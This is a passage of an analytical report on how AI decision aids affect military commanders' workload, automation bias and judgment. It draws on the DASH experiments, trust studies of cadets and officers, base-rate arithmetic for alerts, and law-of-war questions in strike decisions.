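In a second experiment, the researchers tested a way of choosing which objects to send to a person. For each object, the software compares the expected penalty for its own decision with the expected penalty for a decision by a person who has a given number of other objects to check. The researchers set the penalty at 12 points for missing a hostile object and 8 for a false alarm. If the software puts the chance that an object is hostile at 40 percent, its expected penalty is 4.8 points with either label. The expected penalty for a person who follows the rules correctly is about 0.8 points, so a human check reduces the expected penalty by four points.

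If the software estimates a 2 percent chance that an object is a threat, labelling it harmless loses 0.24 points on average. Sending it to a person to check would lose slightly more, about 0.4 points, because the person sometimes makes mistakes. As the person's load rises, they make more mistakes, and fewer objects are worth sending.

The researchers compared this method with one that sent the person seven objects at random from each batch of 30. Their method led to significantly lower penalties among the 14 participants whose data they kept. Both methods sent people roughly the same number of objects, so the improvement came from choosing them better. A commander's display could use the same principle, but it would need trustworthy probabilities and an agreed penalty for each kind of mistake. The experiment used arbitrary points, whereas in war somebody would have to decide how many false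 alarms are as bad as one missed attacker.

Neither the queue model nor this experiment allows for the extra work that mistakes create. Hubbard, Kott and Martin (2016), in *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams*, built a model of a headquarters that receives orders from above and requests for decisions from the field. Its error rate is low when it has little to do and climbs steeply once the load passes a certain level. Each wrong command leads to a number of new requests, K, as subordinates ask for help with the consequences. When the flow of work is steady, the headquarters must handle

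total decisions = orders from above / (1 − K × share of commands that are wrong)

Suppose 40 orders arrive each hour and each mistake creates two new requests. If 10 percent of decisions are wrong, the headquarters has to make 50 each hour. If 25 percent are wrong, it has to make 80. But the larger load causes more mistakes, which bring in still more requests. When Hubbard and colleagues simulated a larger chain of command, its performance stayed almost level as orders increased and then suddenly collapsed. Overload at one point spread to the levels above and below. A junior commander might therefore appear to be coping well even when close to the limit.

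They suggest remedies such as shedding excess work, giving lower levels more authority, and letting subordinates act unless a superior objects. K is smaller when people in the field can correct a bad order themselves. In this model, mission command therefore protects the headquarters from its own mistakes, but it adds to the workload of the captain who corrects them. The model is deliberately abstract, and they concede that there is little experimental evidence of such a steep fall in accuracy for complex team decisions.

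### The DASH experiments

The most widely reported measurements of machine speed come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force ran three two-week DASH events in Las Vegas in 2025. Software developers built tools for air battle managers and other operators, who then tried them in simulated combat.

In the first experiment, in April, American and Canadian operators worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's initial results, in which operators using the software made decisions seven times faster, dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the programme, claimed that the quality of decisions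 also improved in the Air Force Research Laboratory's release *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). But he also described the machines' errors as "on par with human error", which suggests that the operators made more decisions of much the same quality. They had also practised on one scenario before they received the software, so some of the gain may have come from experience.

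DASH 2, held in the summer, dealt with the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. That is more than 100 solutions a minute, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to review one tool's output.

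The AI tools described in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent, so a person could look at the first few and ignore the rest. The person's cognitive load then depends on how many options the screen displays, and the quality of the decision depends partly on whether the good options are ranked near the top.

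The time a person spends checking the software's output also reduces how much time it saves. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, said that the software generated ten options in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. The software was ready 120 times sooner. If a battle manager then spent one minute checking each of the ten options, the whole job would take about ten minutes, little more than a third less than the human staff took. Checking only the top option would reduce the total to just over a minute. Most of the possible time saving therefore depends on how many options the battle manager leaves unchecked.

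Accounts of the software's accuracy in DASH 2 seem to conflict. Henley, in an Air Force release, calls it "on par with human performance". A few days later, Claude told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was software that picks an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

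Both statements can be true, because Henley was comparing the software with people, who also make mistakes, while Claude was talking about whether the plans would work. In one case, 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Even if people also get 30 percent wrong, the software's mistakes take longer to find. At that rate, a team that writes three plans has about one faulty plan to catch, while a team that receives ten from the software has about three, and nobody on the team knows the reasoning behind them.

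In September, DASH 3 set a broader task, in which American, Canadian and British operators had to produce complete courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled naval vessel. This was the trial that War on the Rocks described, in which AI produced plans in under a minute and 97 percent were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their plans were viable. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* attributes the 97 percent to the best of the AI systems.

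The comparison is therefore between the best of several machines and the human operators as a whole. The average tool may have done much worse than 97 percent, and the best human team may have done much better than 48. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* explains that the two sides also prepared differently. Both started from about 20 pages of documents, ranging from the commander's intent to tables of missile performance. The developers of the winning tool had converted all of it for their software beforehand, while the operators had to read and remember it.

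Most of the operators had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved space, the sea and electronic warfare. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Weather had caused trouble in Claude's example from DASH 2, but the simulation could not fully represent it, so people added its effects by hand.

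The comparison is still useful because people at war also face unfamiliar problems while tired. The human planners in DASH 3 often forgot or misremembered what they had read, as happens when a task exceeds working memory. Even software that only made the missile tables easy to consult could reduce the load on memory, no matter who wrote the plan.

A fairer test would give the same operators equally difficult problems with and without the software, in varying order, and count the time they spend finishing the machine's drafts. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Finding and fixing the other 20 percent may be quick or may take most of the effort. According to War on the Rocks, reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from building one. Generating courses of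 action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's own scheme, so saving a large share of the time on that step may save a much smaller share of the total.

The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' cognitive load during DASH 2, but Henley's account gives only a general conclusion that AI can speed up decisions and keep people at the centre of the process. DefenseScoop similarly reported early signs of much faster decisions from a larger experiment in May 2026, while analysis was still under way. A photograph caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes specialists analysing workload data at another DASH event on 22 July 2026.

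Elizabeth Frost, who leads DASH for the laboratory, drew on that event when she said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's cognitive resources. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports her remark, but neither it nor the other accounts give workload scores. The accounts support the claim that software produces options faster, but they don't show how hard the operators had to work to use those options.

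### An aid that responds to where the commander looks

In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) published measurements of both performance and attention from a much smaller experiment. They recruited 25 students with military training or experience, whose average age was 22. Each played a mission commander who used three drones to protect a convoy in hostile territory. Four large displays showed the map, the messages and the state of the mission, and the researchers twice pulled each participant away to do another task.

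An eye-tracker recorded where the participant was looking. If the participant did not notice an important event, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the display showed a message, a change of colour or a flashing box. This aid followed fixed rules, used no AI and left the participant to decide what to do. Each participant carried out one mission with the aid and one without it, and the order varied between participants.

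The researchers scored each mission mainly on the convoy's condition at the end, and also on completion time and the reporting of late strikes. Scores were higher on average with the aid, but only participants who did the unaided mission first clearly improved. Those who started with the aid scored about the same on both missions.

Practice may explain the difference. People who received the aid in their second mission benefited from both the aid and the earlier practice. For the others, practice may have made up for losing the aid. Jei and colleagues also suggest that the aid may be most useful to people who already know the task, in which case it would help inexperienced leaders less. In DASH 1, everyone received the software second, so nobody can separate its effect from that of practice in this way.

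The aid did not measurably reduce cognitive load. Pupil size was about the same with and without it, and any gain in how quickly participants made their first decision after an interruption could have been due to chance. Participants spent less time looking at the bar showing the convoy's health when they had the aid, but the researchers think this may be because the convoy was suffering less damage. With so few participants and such an indirect measure, the study could easily have missed a small reduction in load.

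Better performance at about the same load is still worth having. This aid probably added little work because it appeared only when someone had missed a change, and 88 percent of participants did not notice the cues. It helped people find what was already on the screen, whereas a tool that offers 300 solutions to a problem gives them more to read.

### Faster orders and the units that receive them

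The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI mainly to write up its own officers' thinking. Three captains on the brigade staff described the results for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, the staff completed three operations orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains consider much faster than most brigades manage there. They think it matters more that working faster gave the commander and staff time to understand the problem, picture the fight and decide how much risk to accept.

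In one case, the lead planner stood at a map and explained a defensive operation for 20 minutes, with additions from the intelligence and fire support officers. Transcription software recorded the discussion, and half an hour later another AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order. The staff also used AI to pull tasks and deadlines out of the division's order, keep timelines consistent when the plan changed, and generate awkward questions about the plan.

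The officers devised the courses of action themselves, whereas in DASH 3 machines did. Doing that work themselves probably made the output easier to check, because a planner who has just explained an operation should notice if the draft has changed it. A battle manager who receives a plan from software has to work out its logic first.

The captains still had to check the drafts, and they found wrong unit names, invented control measures and reversed phase lines (map lines used to coordinate movement). Some travel time estimates were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Any of these mistakes could have caused units to miss a meeting or troops to fire on their own side. The section chiefs caught them because they refused to trust the drafts. A brigade has several such experts, each responsible for one part of the order, but a company commander has no equivalent staff.

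The captains were judging their own work, in a training area with good connections and no enemy interference with the network. They do not compare their brigade with a similar one working without AI, and they do not measure cognitive load. Their account is most convincing about which staff tasks became quicker.

Their subordinates should have gained planning time. The Army expects a headquarters to use no more than a third of the time available and leave the rest to the units below. Suppose 72 hours remain before an operation and each level uses a third of the time it receives. The brigade takes 24 hours and the battalion 16, which gives the company commander nearly 11 hours to plan and leaves the platoons about 21. If the brigade took 36 hours instead, the company commander would have 8 hours and the platoons 16.

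The brigade also sent its battalions a warning order within an hour of receiving its own orders. A warning order tells units what is coming so they can start preparing before the full plan arrives. That early notice may have helped company commanders as much as the faster final order did, but the captains do not report how much time the battalions and companies got or how they used it.

Easier drafting could also lead to more revisions, which would use up some of the time it saves. When a staff can revise an order and all its timelines in minutes, it has less reason to hold back a small change. After each change, a company commander has to check the map again and then update the platoon leaders, who may already have briefed their soldiers. A faster headquarters can therefore send work to a company faster without increasing the company's capacity to handle it.

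## Judging whether an AI prediction is reliable

When software sends a company more alerts, somebody has to decide which ones to believe. To judge a single alert, a junior commander needs to know four things:

- the hit rate, which is the share of real targets that the system marks
- the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless objects that it marks by mistake
- the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the objects it examines
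- how closely today's conditions resemble those in which testers measured the hit rate and the false-alarm rate

Testers can supply the two error rates before an operation, and intelligence staff can estimate the base rate. The captain is often the best judge of the conditions, having seen snow or smoke that the tests may never have included. In this sense the whole unit judges the prediction. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, similarly describes thinking in combat units as spread across people, tools and surroundings. In a firefight, however, the captain may get the alert without knowing the error rates or the base rate.

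### What an alert is worth

Suppose the software examines 1,000 objects along a road, and 20 of them, or 2 percent, are enemy vehicles. With a hit rate of 90 percent, it marks 18 of the 20. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it also marks 49 of the 980 harmless objects. The captain receives 67 alerts, and only 18 of them, about 27 percent, are right. In general,

share of alerts that are right = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

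where b is the base rate, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Most people would expect a higher figure from a system with such low error rates. It labels 949 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate. But software that never raised an alert would be 98 percent accurate on the same road. A captain who knows only the advertised figure therefore knows almost nothing about how likely an alert is to be correct.

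The same software gives much better alerts where real targets are more common:

| Real targets per 1,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Real targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% | 10 |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% | 20 |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% | 50 |

A captain who moves from a quiet rear area to the enemy's main line of advance should give the same AI alert far more weight, but be less reassured by the absence of an alert. About one unmarked object in 470 is an enemy vehicle when there are 20 real targets, compared with about one in ten when there are 500.

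When targets are rare, the share of alerts that are correct depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the hit rate. On the first road, raising the hit rate from 90 to 95 percent increases that share only from 27 to 28 percent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent increases it to about 65 percent. If unfamiliar farm machinery doubles the false-alarm rate to 10 percent, the share falls to about 16 percent.

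A second look helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the software's errors. If a platoon checks each of the 67 alerts from another angle and is just as accurate as the software, it will confirm about 16 of the 18 real vehicles and only two or three of the 49 harmless objects. About 87 percent of the confirmed alerts will then be right. But at 40 seconds each, the checks will take about 45 minutes.

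This work is still necessary when the system gives a confidence score, because the meaning of the score also depends on the base rate. Suppose testers used equal numbers of vehicles and harmless objects and found that, of every 100 objects with a score of 0.87, 87 were vehicles and 13 were harmless. On the first road there are 49 harmless objects for every vehicle, so for every 87 vehicles with that score there will be 13 × 49, or 637, harmless objects. The chance that an object with a score of 0.87 is a vehicle is then only about 12 percent, even if everything looks as it did in the test. The enemy can also change how things look, for example by using decoys, and a good decoy gets a high score because it has the features the model uses to identify a tank.

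### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when a captain calls artillery onto a tractor that the software has labelled an armoured vehicle. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the software did not flag it. For example, a battle manager who watches only for alerts may overlook an aircraft that is plainly visible on the radar.

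People can also reject a machine's output when it is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. The opposite error, relying too much on automation, contributed to the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003.

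Calibrated trust avoids both extremes by matching reliance to how reliable the system is in each situation. On the road with 20 enemy vehicles, a captain has good reason to check an alert before firing. Where half the objects are enemy vehicles, double-checking every alert could give the enemy time to fire first.

Checking an alert adds to cognitive load because the captain has to keep the alert in mind while finding the same spot on the drone feed or the map, compare the two, and then return to the interrupted task. The check can also fail. Some people do not look at the other evidence, some look and explain away the contradiction, and some look at it without taking it in. An order to check every alert addresses only the first of these failures.

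The more accurate an AI system is, the more checking its outputs can seem like a waste of time. If 99 of every 100 outputs are right and each check takes 40 seconds, a captain spends an average of over an hour checking for each error found. If only 70 are right, finding an error takes just over two minutes. A sensible person will check the more accurate system less often, and so will miss a larger share of its few mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

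Too many false alarms lead people to ignore a system. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2023 industry survey in which cybersecurity teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 percent of them and considered 83 percent false. They fear the same for a submarine technician who watches a network of nearly a thousand devices, where some alerts can never clear because the equipment arrived with the fault. Ignoring such a display is reasonable given that experience, but the technician may then miss a real intrusion.

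### Experiments with imperfect aids

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer aid. Eighty student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Half had only their instruments, while the others also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The researchers told both groups that the instruments were completely reliable.

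The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who used it did worse overall than those without it. Both groups had the same trustworthy instruments, so the students with the computer could have caught its mistakes by checking the instruments. This is strong evidence that an aid can make people more likely to miss things they would otherwise notice, though the participants were student volunteers with nothing at stake.

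An aid can still improve average performance. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* describes a related experiment in which people with an aid responded correctly about 89 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for those without one. The gain came when the aid was right, which was 88 percent of the time. Its users were therefore almost exactly as accurate as the aid itself. They may have been passing on its answers, or they may have caught some of its mistakes and added a similar number of their own. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it is wrong, how serious its mistakes are and how well people do without it.

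Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had eighteen participants choose which targets to engage in a simulated command task. Reliable software made their decisions faster. When the more reliable versions failed, participants lost more accuracy with software that recommended a decision than with software that only organised the information. When the software failed more often, both types reduced accuracy. Someone who has to compare the options is probably more likely to notice a mistake than someone who is given the answer, but the comparison takes effort. Software that reduces the work most may therefore do the most harm when it is wrong.

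*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) found that professional controllers also did significantly worse when their software was imperfect, although reliable software helped them detect conflicts between aircraft better and sooner. The study found weak evidence that software prone to misses did more harm than software prone to false alarms, perhaps because a false alarm at least directs attention to an aircraft, while a miss gives the controller no reason to look. The controllers also felt more confident about working without the software after using the imperfect version, so experiencing its failures may make people more ready to take over.

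Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt personally accountable were more likely to check the automation against other evidence and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over their data, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

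Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that had not been there. After a bad decision, a commander may likewise sincerely but wrongly claim to have checked an alert against the drone feed. For investigators, recordings of what was on the screen and where the commander looked would be better evidence than an interview.

### Knowledge of AI and wrong advice

Military experiments on AI advice are rare, so the largest relevant study used civilians. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged partly hidden images of ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

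In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the source as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. The main measure was how often people changed their answers, which is observed behaviour and so better evidence than a statement of trust.

People with a modest background in AI relied on it more than those with the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn combined measures of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into a single index. After AI advice, people at the bottom of the index had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 percent for those with a modest background and 16 percent for those at the top. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little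 about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

Three points weaken that interpretation. First, changing an answer is a good decision when the advice is right, so a higher rate of changed answers does not by itself show automation bias. Second, very few participants had a strong background in AI (only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly), so the fall at the top of the index is less certain than the rise near the bottom. Third, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, little better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

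In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against what they saw.

| | West Point cadets | Matched civilians |
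|---|---|---|
| Average share of practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Average stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Easy rounds with AI advice in which people changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

On average, the cadets reported slightly more trust in AI than the civilians did but followed its wrong advice less than half as often. Stated trust is therefore a poor guide to what people do when AI advice contradicts them. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, background in AI, stated trust and accuracy in the practice rounds.

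Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Relying more on a well-tested adviser would be sensible in real life, but it didn't help the cadets here because advisers with either description were equally likely to be wrong.

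Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The academy selects its students, and those who volunteered for the study may have been unusually conscientious. The cadets all attended West Point, whereas the civilians came from nine countries and had done the task in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The result shows that cadets can resist bad advice in a simple task, but not which part of their selection or education helped.

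The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easy rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. If the 236 cadets received AI advice in four-ninths of their five easy rounds, as the design intended, there would be about 524 such rounds, and the researchers counted 516. They seem to have included rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed on the right answer and the cadet kept it, which is not a rejection of the advice.

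The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because the cadets always gave their own answer before receiving advice, which also forced them to think first. A battle manager who sees the software's label at the same time as the aircraft is not forced to do this, so the cadets' low error rate may not carry over to a real display.

### What officers say they trust

The evidence on rank comes mainly from surveys of stated trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war, each with a different combination of features, and rated their trust in the technology. The sample was nearly 100 officers, according to Lushenko's earlier account for the Modern War Institute, *Trust but Verify*.

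On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Consequences affected trust more than precision did, and average trust was only 0.47 when the technology caused the most civilian deaths. The officers' ratings therefore reflected both how often they expected the technology to be right and how much harm it would do, so they are not simply estimates of reliability.

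One officer wanted precision "above 95% accuracy" for strike systems that left no human to hold accountable. If this means that at least 95 percent of alerts should be right, the standard is very demanding. On the road with 20 enemy vehicles among 1,000 objects, a system with a 90 percent hit rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent to meet it. The example software is "95 percent accurate" in the everyday sense, yet nearly three-quarters of its alerts are false. Officers who set a standard therefore need to specify which percentage they mean.

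A month later, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. They reported more trust in AI than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially if those systems contributed most to the mission. This might worry their future commanders, but it does not contradict the West Point results, because agreeing to use an imperfect system is different from accepting its mistakes.

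Neither survey was representative of the US military or covered the captains and sergeants between these two groups. The differences may come from age, experience or responsibility, all of which change with rank. Professional experience does not reliably protect people from being misled by wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

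### Advice from language models

A language model gives an argument in fluent prose, unlike a detection system, which gives a label and a number. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. They gave people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is often wrong, and an AI assistant secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. People with the assistant did better than those without it when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after mistakes.

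Those participants were civilians solving short puzzles. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to staff work, asking 34 finance professionals to complete a complex valuation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. They used the transcripts to estimate two kinds of cognitive load. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, and extraneous load comes from how information is presented, as when the useful point is buried in unrelated suggestions.

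Professionals who used more of the AI-written content tended to produce better work. Higher extraneous load was associated with worse work, about three times as strongly as intrinsic load was. The strongest predictor of decline was the model changing the subject to a different part of the task. Less experienced professionals gained more from the AI's content but also did worse when extraneous load was high.

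A lieutenant using a chatbot to plan a patrol could have the same experience, receiving useful help along with unrequested advice on fuel, weather and communications. Each piece of advice may be sensible, but the lieutenant has to work out whether it matters now. The finding is tentative because Lepine and colleagues estimated cognitive load from the wording and order of the messages, without measuring it in the people themselves, and the associations they found may have other causes.

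### Time pressure and fatigue

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers more often in harder rounds, and after AI advice the increase was about 3.5 percentage points. But the harder rounds had shorter time limits, hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the increase could reflect haste, poor visibility, boredom or a mixture of these. Relying more on advice is also reasonable when the aircraft is harder to see.

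Shaw and Nave tested time pressure more directly. Time pressure changed how well people solved the puzzles, but they still did better with a correct assistant and worse with a faulty one. In the radar experiment by Kaza and colleagues, participants who received too many objects seemed to make mistakes mostly because they ran out of time to examine them all. These results suggest that much of the harm from time pressure comes from leaving people no time to check. A captain may therefore distrust the software and still act on its output because there is no time to verify it.

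The evidence on fatigue is weaker. The cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, so it did not test them in conditions like the third night of an operation. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. Tired people might check less because checking takes effort, or they might fall back on habit and ignore the software. These experiments do not show which is more likely.

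Conklin and colleagues propose estimating a crew's load from data that a submarine already records. They would treat load as high when, for example, the boat is at periscope depth or tracking more than 15 other vessels. When load is high, the software would handle more of the minor alerts itself and show the technician only the most important ones. This avoids attaching sensors to sailors, but a real intrusion might do the most damage during a busy period.

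The proposed software therefore estimates cyber exposure separately and involves the technician more readily when outside connections are active. It also records every alert it handles alone and requires the technician to review a sample from time to time. The researchers have not tested the design, and they call its central claim, that conditions on board predict how well people review alerts, a hypothesis.

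### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Designers often respond to these problems by having the software explain its output or show how uncertain it is. An explanation helps most when it makes a mistake quicker to find. If the software highlights the part of an image it classified as a gun barrel, the captain can look there and see a fallen tree. If it instead gives a paragraph about how the model weighs different features, the captain has more to read and still has to check the image.

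According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the designs that best reduce automation bias encourage people to question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take a lot of mental effort, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation can therefore do harm by making an output look more trustworthy without helping people test it.

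Hill and Blair warn about plausible but misleading explanations. Research cited by Conklin and colleagues gives this warning some support, finding that a language model's written reasoning often does not match the computation behind its answer. Conklin and colleagues also cite a long-term study of cybersecurity analysts that advises showing people evidence instead of recommendations. This advice is consistent with the results of the simulated command task.

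Their compromise is to vary how much the technician has to read. When the crew has time, the technician can read the whole chain of reasoning. During a busy period, the display would highlight only the step most likely to be wrong. This should reduce reading, but it depends on the software identifying its own weakest step, and a system that has misunderstood a situation may also misidentify that step.

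A displayed confidence score of 0.87 looks precise, but on the road with few enemy vehicles it could mean a 12 percent chance that the object is real. It might be more useful to show the captain that about one in four of today's alerts in this area have been right. That figure already reflects the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, so nobody has to combine them under fire. But somebody has to record which alerts were right, and small samples are unreliable. If five of the first ten alerts were correct, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent.

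Software can also grade its alerts, for example by marking likely threats in red and possible ones in amber. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit warnings about other aircraft, called for more research on whether graded alerts help. The West Point results suggest they might, since the cadets changed their behaviour when given a short description of how well tested an adviser was. The matched civilians hardly responded to the same description, so a display that works for trained users may do nothing for others.

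An accurate reliability grade is useful only if it can change what the commander does. If a captain has 67 alerts and time to look at ten, the grade helps to choose which ten. The grade helps little if the rules require a second look at every target before anyone fires and there is time to look at all of them.

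## Judging whether a recommended action is lawful and right

A captain sees a box on the screen around a farmhouse, correctly labelled "mortar team". If the mortar is shelling a platoon with wounded soldiers in the open, the captain may have good reason to fire at once. If the crew is walking out with raised hands, firing would be a crime. If a family is sheltering in the cellar, whether to fire depends on how much harm the mortar is about to do and whether the platoon can get out of its range. The system makes the same correct prediction in all three cases. Johnson counts the ethical judgment about whether to fire as a separate task, and someone would still have to make it even if the system were perfectly reliable.

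### What the law asks of a junior commander

The law of war requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack, including a captain who calls for artillery, to follow the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The main treaty text on these principles is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the principles.

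Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian buildings. Much of this depends on facts that software can help establish, such as whether an object is a launcher or whether soldiers have used a building all week. But a detector trained on uniforms and weapons will also correctly mark as enemy soldiers those who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The captain must not attack them, and so has to notice the signs of surrender or injury.

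Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the commander anticipates. Software can estimate the harm. If there is a 30 percent chance that four people are in the cellar, and a shell would kill everyone inside, the expected number of civilian deaths is 1.2. No formula converts the military advantage into the same unit. Destroying the mortar matters a great deal while it is hitting the platoon, but hardly at all once the crew has abandoned it. Whoever set the weights behind a ranked target list did not know about this cellar, so someone who knows the situation and the battalion's purpose must judge the advantage and then decide what would be excessive.

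The duty to take precautions applies before and during an attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Software can find the date of the last photograph, list nearby schools and compare the blast of two weapons. Whether another check is feasible depends on the situation. Waiting ten minutes for a second drone may be reasonable when the building is an empty depot, but not when the people inside are killing soldiers.

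A lawful attack can still be the wrong one. A captain may let a mortar crew retreating through a farm go because shelling the farm would turn the village against the battalion for months. The law does not require this restraint, and a system that ranks targets by military value will not recommend it.

### One strike recommendation, question by question

Suppose the screen shows the farmhouse with a confidence score of 0.87, an estimate of two civilians, a recommendation to fire one guided shell, and a warning that the crew will probably move within five minutes. A button below approves the strike. The screen does not show where the estimate of two civilians came from, when anyone last looked at the house, or which other targets the software rejected. It also does not list holding fire as an option.

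The times below are assumptions, not measurements, for a practised captain with a working radio and a drone overhead.

| Question | What software can supply | What people must supply | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this really a mortar team? | The image behind the label | A second look, from the drone or a platoon | 40 seconds |
| How old is the information? | The date of each image and report | A decision on how old is too old | 20 seconds |
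| Who else is there? | A count of the people in view | Local knowledge, and a search for signs of a family | 90 seconds |
| What would the strike gain? | The mortar's range and rate of fire | The platoon's condition and the battalion's purpose | 20 seconds |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | An estimate of the harm | The weighing of harm against advantage | 30 seconds |
| Is there a less harmful way? | Other weapons and their effects | Whether the platoon could move or wait | 45 seconds |
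| Has anything changed? | The live picture | A last look, and the order to fire or stop | 10 seconds |

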